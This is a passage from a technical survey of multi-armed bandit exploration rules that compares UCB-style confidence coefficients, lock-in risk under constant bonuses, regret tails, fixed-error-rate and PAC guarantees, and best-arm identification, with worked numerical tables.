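| MOSS, σ = 1/2 | $2\sqrt{\ln(T/(KN))}$ | 4.3 | 4.3 | worst case without $\sqrt{\ln T}$ |
| Optimally confident UCB, α = 3, ψ = 2 | $\sqrt{3\ln(2T/t)}$ | 4.0 | 1.4 | worst case without $\sqrt{\ln T}$, and the right order on each problem |
| Ada-UCB | about $\sqrt{2\ln(T/H)}$ | 3.3 | 3.3 | worst case without $\sqrt{\ln T}$, and best leading constant |

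Here H is the number of times Ada-UCB has pulled the arm, multiplied by its estimate of how many arms are in competition. H is 100 at both rounds.

The coefficient of the neglected arm rises only under UCB1 and KL-UCB. The other four rules use the run length T, so they can explore strongly from the start and do not need to raise the coefficient later. Their coefficients still depend on log T, and the Lai–Robbins bound makes that dependence unavoidable. An anytime rule raises its coefficient during the run only because it must achieve the same dependence without knowing T.

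These refinements have a statistical drawback. In *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) studied how well the arms' means can be estimated from the data of a bandit run, such as a clinical trial. They call a rule stable if, in long runs, the number of pulls of each arm settles close to a fixed, non-random number. Under a stable rule, the usual normal-theory confidence intervals are valid in long runs. A version of UCB1 that uses $\ln T$ is stable. MOSS, anytime MOSS, optimally confident UCB, Ada-UCB and several KL-based relatives are not, and in simulations their arm averages didn't follow a normal distribution. Praharaj and Khamaru leave open whether any stable rule can reach a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Someone who wants both a high reward during the run and reliable estimates of the arms' means afterward therefore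 has a reason to accept the extra $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

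## What happens when the coefficient is too small

A coefficient that grows like $\sqrt{\ln t}$ can still be too small if the number multiplying the logarithm is too low. On some problems, regret then grows like a power of T. With a constant coefficient, regret eventually grows in proportion to T. In both cases, regret grows this fast because the best arm sometimes has bad luck early on and the player stops pulling it for a long time or for good. This is rare, so thousands of rounds can pass before it adds more regret than the exploration that would have prevented it.

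### The critical rate

Take two arms with Gaussian rewards, where A is slightly better than B. Suppose A's first reward falls d standard deviations below B's true mean. The player keeps pulling B, whose score settles close to its true mean, and returns to A only when A's bonus reaches d standard deviations. With a coefficient of $\sqrt{2\ln t}$, that happens at about round $e^{d^2/2}$, which is round 90 for d = 3, round 3,000 for d = 4 and round 270,000 for d = 5.

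Bad luck on this scale has a probability of about $e^{-d^2/2}$, ignoring factors that change more slowly. A wait of W rounds therefore has a probability of about 1/W. Waits of about 10,000 rounds are ten times as long as waits of about 1,000 rounds but also ten times as rare, so both add about the same amount to expected regret. Each tenfold increase in T allows waits ten times as long, which add about that amount again, so expected regret grows like ln T.

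For rewards between 0 and 1 and a bonus of $\sqrt{\rho\ln t/N}$, the coefficient is $2\sqrt{\rho\ln t}$, measured in worst-case widths. The wait becomes $W = e^{d^2/(4\rho)}$ and has probability of about $W^{-2\rho}$, so waits of length $W$ add to expected regret in proportion to $W^{1-2\rho}$. Longer waits therefore add less when ρ is above 1/2 and more when it is below. In the second case, waits that last the whole run make expected regret grow like $T^{1-2\rho}$. At ρ = 1/2, the coefficient is $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ again.

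*Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui, 2011) proves this rate. For any ρ below 1/2, regret on every problem with rewards in [0, 1] grows no faster than $T^{1-2\rho}$, up to an arbitrarily small power of $T$, and on some problems it grows that fast. The upper bound follows the UCB1 proof. A confidence bound fails at round t with probability about $t^{-2\rho}$ times a logarithmic factor, and for ρ below 1/2 these probabilities add up to about $T^{1-2\rho}/(1-2\rho)$.

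The example for the lower bound has two arms. Arm A is a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, and arm B always pays $1/2 - \Delta$, slightly less than A's mean. Once the player has pulled A about $\rho\ln T/\Delta$ times, A's bonus is at most $\sqrt\Delta$ through round T, the end of the run. If A's average is by then more than $\sqrt\Delta$ below B's payoff, A's score stays below that payoff. B's score is its payoff plus a bonus, so it stays higher than A's, and the player never pulls A again.

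A start this bad has a probability of roughly $T^{-2\rho(1+\sqrt\Delta)^2}$ and adds nearly ΔT to the regret. With ρ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.01, regret therefore grows at least like $T^{0.52}$, and the exponent approaches 0.6 as the gap shrinks.

A coefficient below the critical rate can still give a bonus that looks generous. With ρ = 0.2, the bonus is 2.7 widths at round 10,000 and 3.3 at round 1,000,000. The failure can also be hard to see in a simulation. With ρ = 0.4, the worst-case rate is $T^{0.2}$, which rises from 6.3 at 10,000 rounds to 16 at a million. Over the same range, ln T rises from 9.2 to 13.8, so the two are hard to tell apart when the constants are unknown.

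### Small ρ on easy problems

The same low ρ does very well when rewards carry little noise. If two arms give fixed rewards that differ by Δ, an unlucky pull can't mislead the player. Salomon and colleagues show that the player then pulls the worse arm at most $\rho\ln T/\Delta^2 + 1$ times, and that this bound is accurate for long runs. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 21 pulls with ρ = 0.2 and 205 with UCB1's ρ = 2.

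Salomon and colleagues prove that no rule can fully adapt its exploration to how noisy a problem is. Given any rule whose regret on every problem grows more slowly than every power of T, and any UCB rule with ρ below 0.4, no third rule can match the better of the two on every problem.

The proof uses two arms, one that always pays 0 and one that always pays 0.75. A player who has seen only zeros from the first arm can't rule out that it pays 1 with probability above 0.75, which would make it the better arm. A Lai–Robbins type of argument shows that, to keep regret low on such problems too, the player must pull the zero arm about 0.72 ln T times. UCB with ρ = 0.2 pulls it only about 0.36 ln T times, so it would do badly on a problem where that arm usually pays 1.

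The amount of exploration a player needs therefore depends on how much regret the player will tolerate on other problems. Salomon and colleagues show that if a rule may have regret up to about $T^\alpha$ on any problem, the minimum number of pulls of an inferior arm falls to a fraction 1 − α of the usual logarithmic amount. For UCB with ρ below 1/2, that fraction is 2ρ.

### Underestimated noise

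A player can also fall below the critical rate by underestimating the standard deviation. If the true value is $\sigma_0$ and the player assumes a smaller σ, a coefficient of $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ amounts to only $(\sigma/\sigma_0)\sqrt{2\ln t}$ true widths, which has the same effect as setting $2\rho = \sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$.

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that when the coefficient is too small, regret in Gaussian problems can grow like a power of T, and that the power can be arbitrarily close to 1 if the best arm is noisy enough. By the waiting-time argument, the power is $1 - \sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$, where $\sigma$ is the assumed standard deviation of the noise and $\sigma_0$ is the best arm's true one. Noise 50% larger than assumed gives $T^{0.56}$, and noise twice as large gives $T^{0.75}$. Fan and Glynn also found that regret suffers similarly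 when successive rewards from an arm are correlated, because correlated rewards carry less information about the mean than independent ones. Setting the coefficient to exactly $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ relies on knowing the true noise level, and the larger constant in UCB1 gives some protection if the assumed level is wrong.

### Between a logarithm and a constant

The coefficient can grow much more slowly than $\sqrt{\ln t}$ if the player only wants average regret per round to go to zero. Salomon and colleagues show that a coefficient of $2\sqrt{\gamma\ln\ln t}$ achieves this for any γ above 1/2. With γ = 1, the coefficient is 2.98 at round 10,000 and 3.24 at round 1,000,000. Their bound on total regret in that case is about T/ln T, which is a weak guarantee because the bound on average regret falls only as fast as 1/ln T.

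The threshold γ = 1/2 corresponds to a coefficient of $\sqrt{2\ln\ln t}$. The law of the iterated logarithm gives the same expression for how many standard errors a running average strays from its true mean as sampling continues indefinitely. So the average eventually falls more than any fixed number of standard errors below its mean, which is the basic problem with a constant coefficient.

### Lock-in under a constant coefficient

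Suppose the player uses a constant β with two arms, σ = 1, and A better than B by Δ. A permanent lock-in goes like this:

1. A gets some poor rewards. After n pulls, its score, which is its average plus $\beta/\sqrt n$, falls below B's true mean.
2. The player pulls B. A's average doesn't change, its number of pulls doesn't change and neither does the coefficient, so A's score stays exactly where it was.
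3. B's average settles towards its true mean while its bonus shrinks. B's score comes down towards that mean, usually without ever dipping below A's score.
4. The player pulls B for the rest of the run and loses Δ in every round.

After a poor start for A, the player still returns to it if A's score stops above B's true mean, because B's score eventually drops below A's. Permanent lock-in requires A's score to be below B's mean, which means that A's average must be below A's own mean by more than the gap between the two means plus β widths.

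With a growing coefficient, A's score keeps rising during step 2, so the player always comes back. *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) describes these returns late in a run. If a neglected arm gives a high reward when the player returns to it, the player usually pulls it several more times in a row. The extra pulls are useful if that arm is the best one, but they lose a little reward when it isn't.

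Under a constant β, expected regret grows linearly in T because the lock-in probability p doesn't depend on T. A lock-in adds about ΔT to regret, so lock-ins add about pΔT to expected regret. A larger β makes p smaller, but the growth is still linear.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, give a short argument that p is above zero. For Gaussian arms A and B with means 1 and 0, they find a lower bound on the chance that the player pulls A once and never again. For this to happen, A's first reward must be very low and, independently, B's running average must never fall far enough for the player to return to A. The normal distribution gives the probability of the low reward. For B's average, they use a martingale inequality, which bounds the chance that a random walk ever crosses a sloping line. Their bound is loose,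 but tightening the same steps gives a probability of at least 0.0036, or about one run in 280, for β = 2 and a gap of 0.5.

*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for people instead of algorithms. Each person chooses once, in their own interest, after seeing the results of earlier choices. They may be optimistic, but only within a confidence interval whose size depends on a constant η, which plays the role of β². The paper proves that if people start with enough data about both arms, then with probability at least about $e^{-O(\eta)}$, nobody ever chooses the better arm. This bound becomes uninformative once η is of order ln T, which corresponds to a coefficient β of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

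### How long a constant stays ahead

A constant coefficient reduces exploration in every run but causes large losses in a few. In short runs the benefit of exploring less outweighs those losses, and we can estimate the run length at which it no longer does.

With two arms whose rewards have Gaussian noise (σ = 1) and means that differ by Δ = 0.5, a fixed coefficient β leads to about $\beta^2/\Delta^2$ exploratory pulls of the worse arm, B, as in the Lai–Robbins comparison. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the regret from exploration is about $\beta^2/\Delta$, which is 8 for β = 2 and 18 for β = 3. With a coefficient of $\sqrt{2\ln t}$, it is about $2\ln T/\Delta$, or 4 ln T.

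For the lock-ins, write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. After n pulls, A's score is below B's true mean with probability $\Phi(-(\beta+\Delta\sqrt n))$. A permanent lock-in requires this to happen for some n, so

$$p \le \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\Phi\left(-(\beta+\Delta\sqrt n)\right).$$

For β = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the terms are 0.0062 after one pull, 0.0034 after two and 0.0021 after three, and the sum is 0.0163. The first four pulls account for 80% of the sum, so most of the lock-in risk comes early. For β = 3, the sum is 0.00048. A permanent lock-in adds about 0.5 to the regret each round, so the estimated regret is 8 + 0.0081T for β = 2 and 18 + 0.00024T for β = 3.

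| Rounds T | Constant 2 | Constant 3 | $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 18 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 20 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 822 | 42 | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,146 | 258 | 55 |

By this estimate, a constant coefficient of 2 does better than the growing coefficient until about 2,900 rounds, and a constant of 3 does better until about 120,000. The constant 2 does better than 3 up to about 1,300 rounds. The smaller coefficient also did better in the short, 200-round tests in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, where raising the coefficient from 2 to 3 increased regret in all three settings.

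These are leading-order estimates, with errors in both directions. The sum overstates p because it counts the same unlucky run several times, since an average that is too low after two pulls is often still too low after three. If p were at its lower bound of 0.0036, the constant 2 would stay ahead until about 17,000 rounds. The estimate errs in the opposite direction by leaving out runs in which the player neglects A for a long time but eventually returns. It also means little in the first few dozen rounds, because β = 2 calls for 16 pulls of the worse arm.

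Simchi-Levi and colleagues ran simulations that can be used to check the formula, with 5,000 runs of 500 rounds, Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and means of 0.8 and 0.2. One of their settings amounts to a constant coefficient of 1.99. Its average reward was 390.2 out of a possible 400, a regret of 9.8, and the formula gives 9.6. At a coefficient of 1, the formula predicts a regret of 49, more than twice the simulated 23, because small coefficients make the double counting worse. So the estimate seems usable at about 2 and above, though the close match at 2 is probably partly luck.

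The result depends on the gap as follows.

| Gap | Bound on p, β = 2 | Ahead until, β = 2 | Bound on p, β = 3 | Ahead until, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 2,200 | 0.0028 | 78,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 2,900 | 0.00048 | 120,000 |
| 1 | 0.0018 | 7,700 | 0.00004 | 445,000 |

A larger gap makes lock-ins much rarer, since A's average has to fall further. But each lock-in adds more regret per round, and there is less exploration to save, so the break-even point moves much less than p does. Going from β = 2 to β = 3 has a far larger effect than a fourfold change in the gap.

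The table can't be extended to very small gaps, because at a gap of 0.1 and β = 2 the sum is already 0.57, far too high to be a useful estimate. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, note that telling two arms apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, so no player can do it within the run if the gap is below about $1/\sqrt T$. For T = 2,500 that gap is 0.02. Lock-in is common at gaps this small, but even a player who pulled the wrong arm in every round would lose only 50.

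More inferior arms favour the constant, because each one adds regret from exploration while the best arm's chance of being underestimated stays the same. With nine arms that are each 0.5 worse than the best, the break-even point for β = 2 is about 38,000 rounds by the same estimate.

### The cruder rule

A simpler way to judge a constant β is to find the round $T$ at which $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ reaches it. This is $T = e^{\beta^2/2}$, or 7 rounds for β = 2, 90 for β = 3 and about 3,000 for β = 4. These values are too strict as limits on the length of a run. They would rule out a coefficient of 2 for almost any experiment, and in the example above they are too short by a factor of about 400 for β = 2 and 1,300 for β = 3.

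The rule keeps the failure probability at 1/T, so failures add no more than one gap, Δ, to expected regret. But exploration already adds several times ln T, and a player who cuts exploration regret by 20 can accept more than 0.5 in regret from failures and still lower the total.

It also uses the tail bound $e^{-\beta^2/2}$, which at β = 2 is about six times the exact Gaussian probability, and it counts every failed bound as a lost run. A bound fails as soon as A's score drops below A's mean, but a permanent lock-in can happen only if A's score drops below B's mean. After one pull with a gap of 0.5, the probability of such a drop is only 0.006.

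In the leading-order comparison, the constant coefficient $\beta$ starts to be ahead at round $e^{\beta^2/2}$. Until then, $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ is smaller than $\beta$ and explores less. After that round, the constant saves exploration, and the saving grows until losses from lock-ins cancel it.

### What the average hides

Mean regret describes these runs poorly because of rare lock-ins. With β = 2, a gap of 0.5 and 1,000 rounds, the estimated mean is 16, but most runs have a regret of about 8, and at most about one in 60 has a regret close to 500. Someone who repeats the experiment 20 times has at least a 72% chance of seeing no permanent lock-in, and would then conclude that the mean regret is about 8.

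Simchi-Levi and colleagues show the pattern in histograms of total reward from their 500-round runs. Under the standard bonus, most runs finish well, but a separate cluster earns around 100, which is what a player gets from pulling the worse arm throughout. The cluster grows as the coefficient shrinks. With four arms, there are clusters around 200 and 300, from runs stuck on the third-best and second-best arms.

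A growing coefficient makes such runs rarer but doesn't remove them. Fan and Glynn prove that, for rules that reach the Lai–Robbins limit, the probability of a regret above x falls only like 1/x, on a logarithmic scale and up to regrets proportional to T. This agrees with the waiting-time argument, in which a wait of W rounds has a probability of about 1/W. They also confirm that very large regret arises when the best arm gives low rewards in its first few pulls, while the averages of the inferior arms look typical.

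For a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, typical regret is about 37 by Fan and Glynn's results, with a standard deviation of about 17. If we take the 1/T probability at face value, there is also a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of losing up to 5,000. This adds only 0.5 to the mean but raises the standard deviation over all runs from about 17 to about 53. Fan and Glynn show that the average of regret raised to a power p above 1 grows at least roughly like $T^{p-1}$, so these rare runs should matter to a player who dislikes large losses, even though they barely change the mean.

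Simchi-Levi and colleagues bound the probability of pulling the best arm only once. With a coefficient of $\sqrt{\eta\ln T}$, that probability is at least about $T^{-2\eta}$, ignoring factors that change more slowly than any power of T. Regret therefore grows at least about as fast as $T^{1-2\eta}$, which is $T^{0.8}$ for η = 0.1. Slack in their proof makes the bound weaker than it could be. The waiting-time argument gives a probability of about $T^{-\eta/2}$, which matches the rate Salomon and colleagues proved, since η = 4ρ. At the standard choice of η = 2, the probability is about 1/T, in line with Fan and Glynn.

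More exploration makes the tail of the regret distribution thinner but raises typical regret by a predictable amount. Fan and Glynn show that exploring 1 + b times as much changes the tail from 1/x to about $1/x^{1+b}$. In the example, replacing $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ with $\sqrt{4\ln t}$ doubles typical regret from 37 to 74 and reduces the chance of a ruined run from about 1/T to about $1/T^2$.

The chance that regret exceeds a large multiple of ln T also depends on whether the player knows T. Salomon and Audibert (2011) study this chance in *Robustness of anytime bandit policies*. For UCB1, the known bound on it falls like $1/(\ln T)^3$. For ρ = 0.6, just above the critical rate, the bound falls like $1/(\ln T)^{0.2}$, which hardly changes between 10,000 rounds and a million. If the player knows T and uses ln T from the first round, the chance is about 1/T.

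When rewards can follow any distribution on [0, 1], no anytime rule, meaning one that doesn't know T in advance, can push the probability of regret well above order ln T below some fixed power of 1/ln T. Suppose an arm has the same reward distribution in two problems but is the best arm in only one of them. Only pulls of the other arms can tell the player which problem it faces. By a round that is a large multiple of ln T, a good anytime rule must already be pulling the apparent best arm nearly all the time, so it has pulled the others only about ln ln T times. The chance that so few pulls mislead the player is a power of 1/ln T, and by then the player has already pulled the wrong arm too often. A player who knows T in advance explores much more in these early rounds.

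Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that if a rule's expected regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem, its probability of regret proportional to T can't fall exponentially fast in any power of T. They propose giving up logarithmic regret and using the bonus $\sigma\sqrt{\eta T\ln T}/N$, which falls like 1/N instead of $1/\sqrt N$. With T = 500 and the setting that worked best in their two-arm test, this amounts to a coefficient of 5.6 after one pull and 0.56 after a hundred, so the player explores heavily while the estimates are unreliable and very little afterwards.

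In those 500-round runs, the new bonus gave an average regret of 6.7, compared with 9.8 for the best of the four standard settings, and the cluster of runs with very high regret almost disappeared. The worst-case regret is still of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ for two arms, and the probability of regret proportional to T falls like $e^{-c\sqrt T}$ for some constant c. However, the player explores for about $\sqrt T$ rounds even when one arm is obviously better.

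A player can also choose an intermediate tradeoff between expected regret and the risk of a much larger regret. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, derive the best possible tradeoff. If a player who knows T accepts expected regret of order $T^b$ on each problem, the probability of a much larger regret can fall as fast as about $e^{-T^b}$, but no faster. If the player doesn't know T, the probability of a regret above x can only fall like $e^{-x^b}$. They compare a player who considers only expected regret to an investor who considers only expected return.

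## Fixed coefficients set from a known budget or error rate

A constant coefficient fails in the long run because the probability of a lock-in doesn't fall as the run gets longer. A player who knows how long the run will be, or how much risk to accept, can choose a large enough constant. The right constant depends on whether the player cares about total reward, the chance of a disaster or only the arm chosen at the end.

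### A known run length

For Gaussian rewards, a horizon rule keeps its coefficient at $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ for the whole run. For 10,000 rounds, that is 4.29, which the growing coefficient $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ reaches only at the end.

The table shows how often each player has pulled the worse of two arms by a given round, with σ = 1, a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000. These are the pull counts at which the two arms have equal scores, ignoring noise.

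| Round | Worse arm's pulls, $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ | Worse arm's pulls, constant 4.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 62 | 62 |

Both players explore equally over the whole run, but the player with the constant coefficient does more of that exploration in the early rounds. This matters most when the best arm, A, starts badly. Suppose A's first reward falls 3.5 standard deviations below B's true mean, and every reward from B equals that mean. The player with the growing coefficient returns to A at about round 740, and the player with the constant does so after about 30 rounds.

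Early exploration also makes very large regrets rarer. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the bonus $\sqrt{2\ln T/N}$, the bound for a given arm and number of pulls fails with probability at most $T^{-4}$. There are at most $KT$ combinations of arm and pull count, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1 - K/T^3$. When they all hold, the player pulls an inferior arm at most about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times. The same argument doesn't work for an anytime rule, because its bounds at round 10 each fail with a probability of about $10^{-4}$, however long the run lasts.

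Salomon and Audibert, crediting earlier work, state that for any power p there is a constant C such that regret exceeds $C\ln T/\Delta$ with probability at most of order $T^{-p}$. Setting p = 1 gives regret of order ln T with probability about 1 − 1/T. They also prove that no anytime rule can achieve this if the player knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This limit applies even to very simple problems, such as one where arm A always pays 0.5 and the player knows that arm B is a coin that pays 1 with probability either 1/4 or 3/4. The limit no longer applies if the player knows the best arm's mean $\mu^*$. For that case, Salomon and Audibert propose pulling the arm with the smallest value of $N(\mu^* - \hat\mu)^2$, with the difference set to zero if the arm's average is above $\mu^*$. This anytime rule matches the guarantee of the horizon rule. In simulations with 100,000 runs each,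 knowing $\mu^*$ helped a lot, while knowing T helped slightly but consistently.

For a gap of 0.5, leading-order estimates suggest that planning for the wrong T adds only modest regret, although Salomon and Audibert warn that a horizon rule may do poorly at rounds other than T. A player who plans for a million rounds and stops after 10,000 has used a coefficient of 5.26 instead of 4.29, which raises regret from exploration by half, from 37 to 55. Running past the planned end adds even less regret. At a coefficient of 4.29, the probability of a permanent lock-in is at most about 1.4 in a million, so a constant set for 10,000 rounds would have lower expected regret than $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ until about round 50 million.

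For a correctly planned run, Ren and Zhang give a bound with small constants. With Gaussian rewards, a coefficient of $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ and at least 200 rounds, regret after the first pull of each arm is at most

$$\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\frac{\sigma^2(2\ln T + 3)}{\Delta_a}.$$

For two arms with σ = 1 and a gap of 0.5, this is 27 at 200 rounds and 43 at 10,000. Chen and colleagues use a larger coefficient, $\sqrt{2\ln(T^2/\delta)}$, and prove a bound of $10\ln(T^2/\delta)\sum_a 1/\Delta_a$. With δ = 0.05, their bound is 272 at 200 rounds, more than the largest possible regret of 100. The comparison is a little unfair because their proof is much shorter and mainly serves to introduce ideas for reinforcement learning.

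Ren and Zhang's formula for the constant that minimises their bound gives about 2.4 for a 200-round run, compared with 3.4 for 10,000 rounds. The formula omits a term that is negligible only in long runs, and including it raises the 200-round value to roughly 2.6. Both 200-round values are closer to the customary 2 than to $\sqrt{2\ln 200} = 3.3$.

### A fixed error rate

Instead of a run length, a player can fix δ, the probability that any confidence bound ever fails. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, built a rule called UCB(δ) on this idea. For K arms and noise with σ = 1, its bonus is

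$$\sqrt{\frac{1+N}{N^2}\left(1+2\ln\frac{K\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The formula depends on the arm's own number of pulls, N, but not on t or T. For two arms and δ = 0.05, the coefficient is 4.3 after one pull, 3.4 after ten, 3.6 after a hundred and 3.9 after a thousand. It falls at first and then rises slowly as the player pulls the arm. An arm's score stays the same while the player doesn't pull it, as it does under a constant coefficient.

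The difficulty is to make a bound hold for every number of pulls without knowing how many there will be. Let S be the sum of the noise in an arm's first N rewards. For any fixed number λ, the quantity $\exp(\lambda S - \lambda^2 N/2)$ has an expected value of at most 1 and doesn't grow on average as N increases. Averaging it over a standard normal λ gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+N}}\exp\left(\frac{S^2}{2(1+N)}\right),$$

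which also starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average. A quantity like this has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Solving for S shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, $|S|$ stays below $\sqrt{2(1+N)\ln(\sqrt{1+N}/\delta)}$ for every N at once. UCB(δ) uses a slightly larger margin and divides δ equally among the arms.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCB(δ) never exceeds

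$$\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\left(3\Delta_a + \frac{16}{\Delta_a}\ln\frac{2K}{\Delta_a\delta}\right),$$

however long the run is. For two arms, a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 164. A typical run should do much better, because the bonus falls below the gap after about 50 pulls of the worse arm, which adds about 25 to the regret.

Regret that stops growing does not contradict the Lai–Robbins bound, because that bound concerns the average over all runs. In a fraction δ of runs, a confidence bound may fail and regret may grow in proportion to T. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that expected regret can therefore be of order δT. Setting δ = 1/T makes this term constant and brings back the usual logarithmic regret, but the player then needs to know T again.

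The δT term is a very cautious estimate of the regret from failed bounds, because few failures lead to a permanent lock-in. With two arms, a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, summing the probabilities over all pull counts gives a lock-in risk below 2 in 100,000, compared with a nominal error rate of 1 in 20. By the leading-order estimate, UCB(0.05) would have lower expected regret than UCB with the coefficient $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ until about four million rounds.

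### Counting mistakes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, each action can also change the state, the situation in which the player makes the next choice. A policy gives an action for every state, and an episode is a fixed number of steps, after which the player starts again. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step. Researchers have used two kinds of guarantee, which conflict in much the same way as constant and growing coefficients.

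Under a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, the player picks an accuracy ε and an error rate δ in advance, and an episode counts as a mistake if its policy is more than ε worse than the best one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of mistakes stays below a limit that depends on the size of the problem, ε and δ, but not on the number of episodes. Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) has a guarantee of this kind. Its simpler variant, MBIE-EB, adds an exploration bonus to each estimated reward, equal to a constant divided by the square root of the number of times the player has tried that action in that state. The player sets the constant in advance from ε, δ and the size of the problem.

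A regret guarantee instead bounds the total shortfall across all episodes. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) describes the weaknesses of both. A PAC method may stay ε/2 below the best policy in every episode, and many PAC methods stop learning once they find a good enough policy. A low-regret method may make infinitely many mistakes, some as bad as possible, provided they become rare. In the paper's medical example, a regret bound can't distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects.

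They also prove that no rule can have both a finite PAC limit for small ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than T, even for two-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose the arms have means 1/2 + ε and 1/2. Under the PAC guarantee, the player usually pulls the second arm only a limited number of times. If the second arm's mean is raised to 1/2 + 2ε, it becomes the better arm. With some probability, its rewards still look like those of the original arm and the player gives up on it for good, so regret in those runs is proportional to T. To avoid this, the player must return to every arm infinitely often, but each return to a bad arm is a mistake, so the number of mistakes has no finite limit.

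A PAC guarantee implies a regret bound, but a weak one. If the player makes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ mistakes that each lose up to 1, and every other episode loses up to $\varepsilon$, regret over $T$ episodes is at most about $1/\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon T$. The best choice, $\varepsilon = T^{-1/3}$, gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, while good methods achieve order $\sqrt T$.

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, in which the limit on mistakes holds for every ε at once with a single error rate δ, so the player doesn't have to choose an accuracy in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policies converge to the best one, and a good enough limit on mistakes also implies regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Neither of the earlier kinds of bonus achieves this. The bounds in MBIE and similar methods eventually fail, by the law of the iterated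 logarithm. Bonuses that contain the logarithm of the number of episodes make the player try every action infinitely often.

Their algorithm, UBEV, uses a confidence width of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln\max(e,n)+\ln(18SAH/\delta)}{n}},$$

where n is how often the player has tried the action in that state and at that step, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Applied to a two-armed bandit with δ = 0.05, the coefficient is 5.1 worst-case widths after one pull, 6.2 after 100 and 6.6 after 10,000. UCB1's coefficient reaches 8.6 by round 10,000, and it also rises for arms that the player ignores.

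In tests on randomly generated problems with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCBVI, a regret-based method. Essentially the only difference was that UCBVI's bonus included the logarithm of the number of episodes. This is some evidence that the smaller bonus helps in practice, though the comparison was brief.

Uniform-PAC reconciles PAC with high-probability regret bounds, but the conflict with expected regret remains. A uniform-PAC method has a finite limit on mistakes, so the impossibility result applies to it, and its expected regret must grow in proportion to T on some problems.

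### When only the final choice counts

Sometimes the player cares only about which arm to recommend at the end. In *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Audibert, Bubeck and Munos contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease, where every patient's outcome matters, with cosmetics tests, where the company mainly needs to find the best product before selling it. The loss in the second case is simple regret, the gap of the recommended arm.

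Chen and colleagues point out that a player with low cumulative regret can also get low simple regret by recommending one of its past choices at random. The recommendation's expected gap then equals the average regret per round, which is 0.0037 for a regret of 37 over 10,000 rounds. But a player who doesn't mind losing reward during the run can do far better.

With two arms, σ = 1, a gap of 0.5 and a budget of 200 rounds, a constant coefficient of 2 leads to about 10 pulls of the worse arm and 190 of the better one, for a cumulative regret of 5. If those counts were fixed in advance, the two averages would be in the wrong order about 6% of the time. Pulling each arm 100 times would raise cumulative regret to 50 but cut the error rate to about 0.02%. Audibert and colleagues note that an equal split is the best strategy for two arms.

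With more arms, an equal split wastes pulls on arms that are clearly bad. The paper therefore proposes UCB-E, which uses the bonus $\sqrt{a/N}$ with a constant a and recommends the arm with the highest average at the end. For rewards between 0 and 1, the coefficient is $2\sqrt a$ worst-case widths. The right value of a depends on how hard the problem is, measured by

$$H_1 = \sum_{i=1}^K \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

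where the best arm's own gap counts as the gap to the second-best arm. For any a up to $\frac{25}{36}(T-K)/H_1$, the probability of recommending a wrong arm is at most $2TK\,e^{-2a/25}$. The strongest guarantee therefore comes from an a that is nearly proportional to the budget, and the error then falls exponentially in T.

A logarithmic bonus can't achieve this. If the player pulls inferior arms only about ln T times, the evidence about them can be misleading with probability $e^{-c\ln T} = T^{-c}$ for some constant c, which falls only as a power of T. Pulling the leading arm more doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the other arms.

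The table compares UCB1 with UCB-E at the largest $a$ that the theorem allows. One of the ten arms has mean 0.7 and the other nine have mean 0.5, so $H_1 = 250$.

| Budget T | a | UCB-E coefficient | UCB1 coefficient at round T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| 100,000 | 278 | 33 | 9.6 |

In a calculation that ignores noise, UCB-E uses roughly 35% of any of these budgets on the nine inferior arms. At 100,000 rounds, that adds about 7,100 to cumulative regret, compared with about 890 for UCB1. At 1,000 rounds, though, UCB1 explores more than UCB-E does with the theorem's $a$. That budget is only four times $H_1$, too small to identify the best arm reliably.

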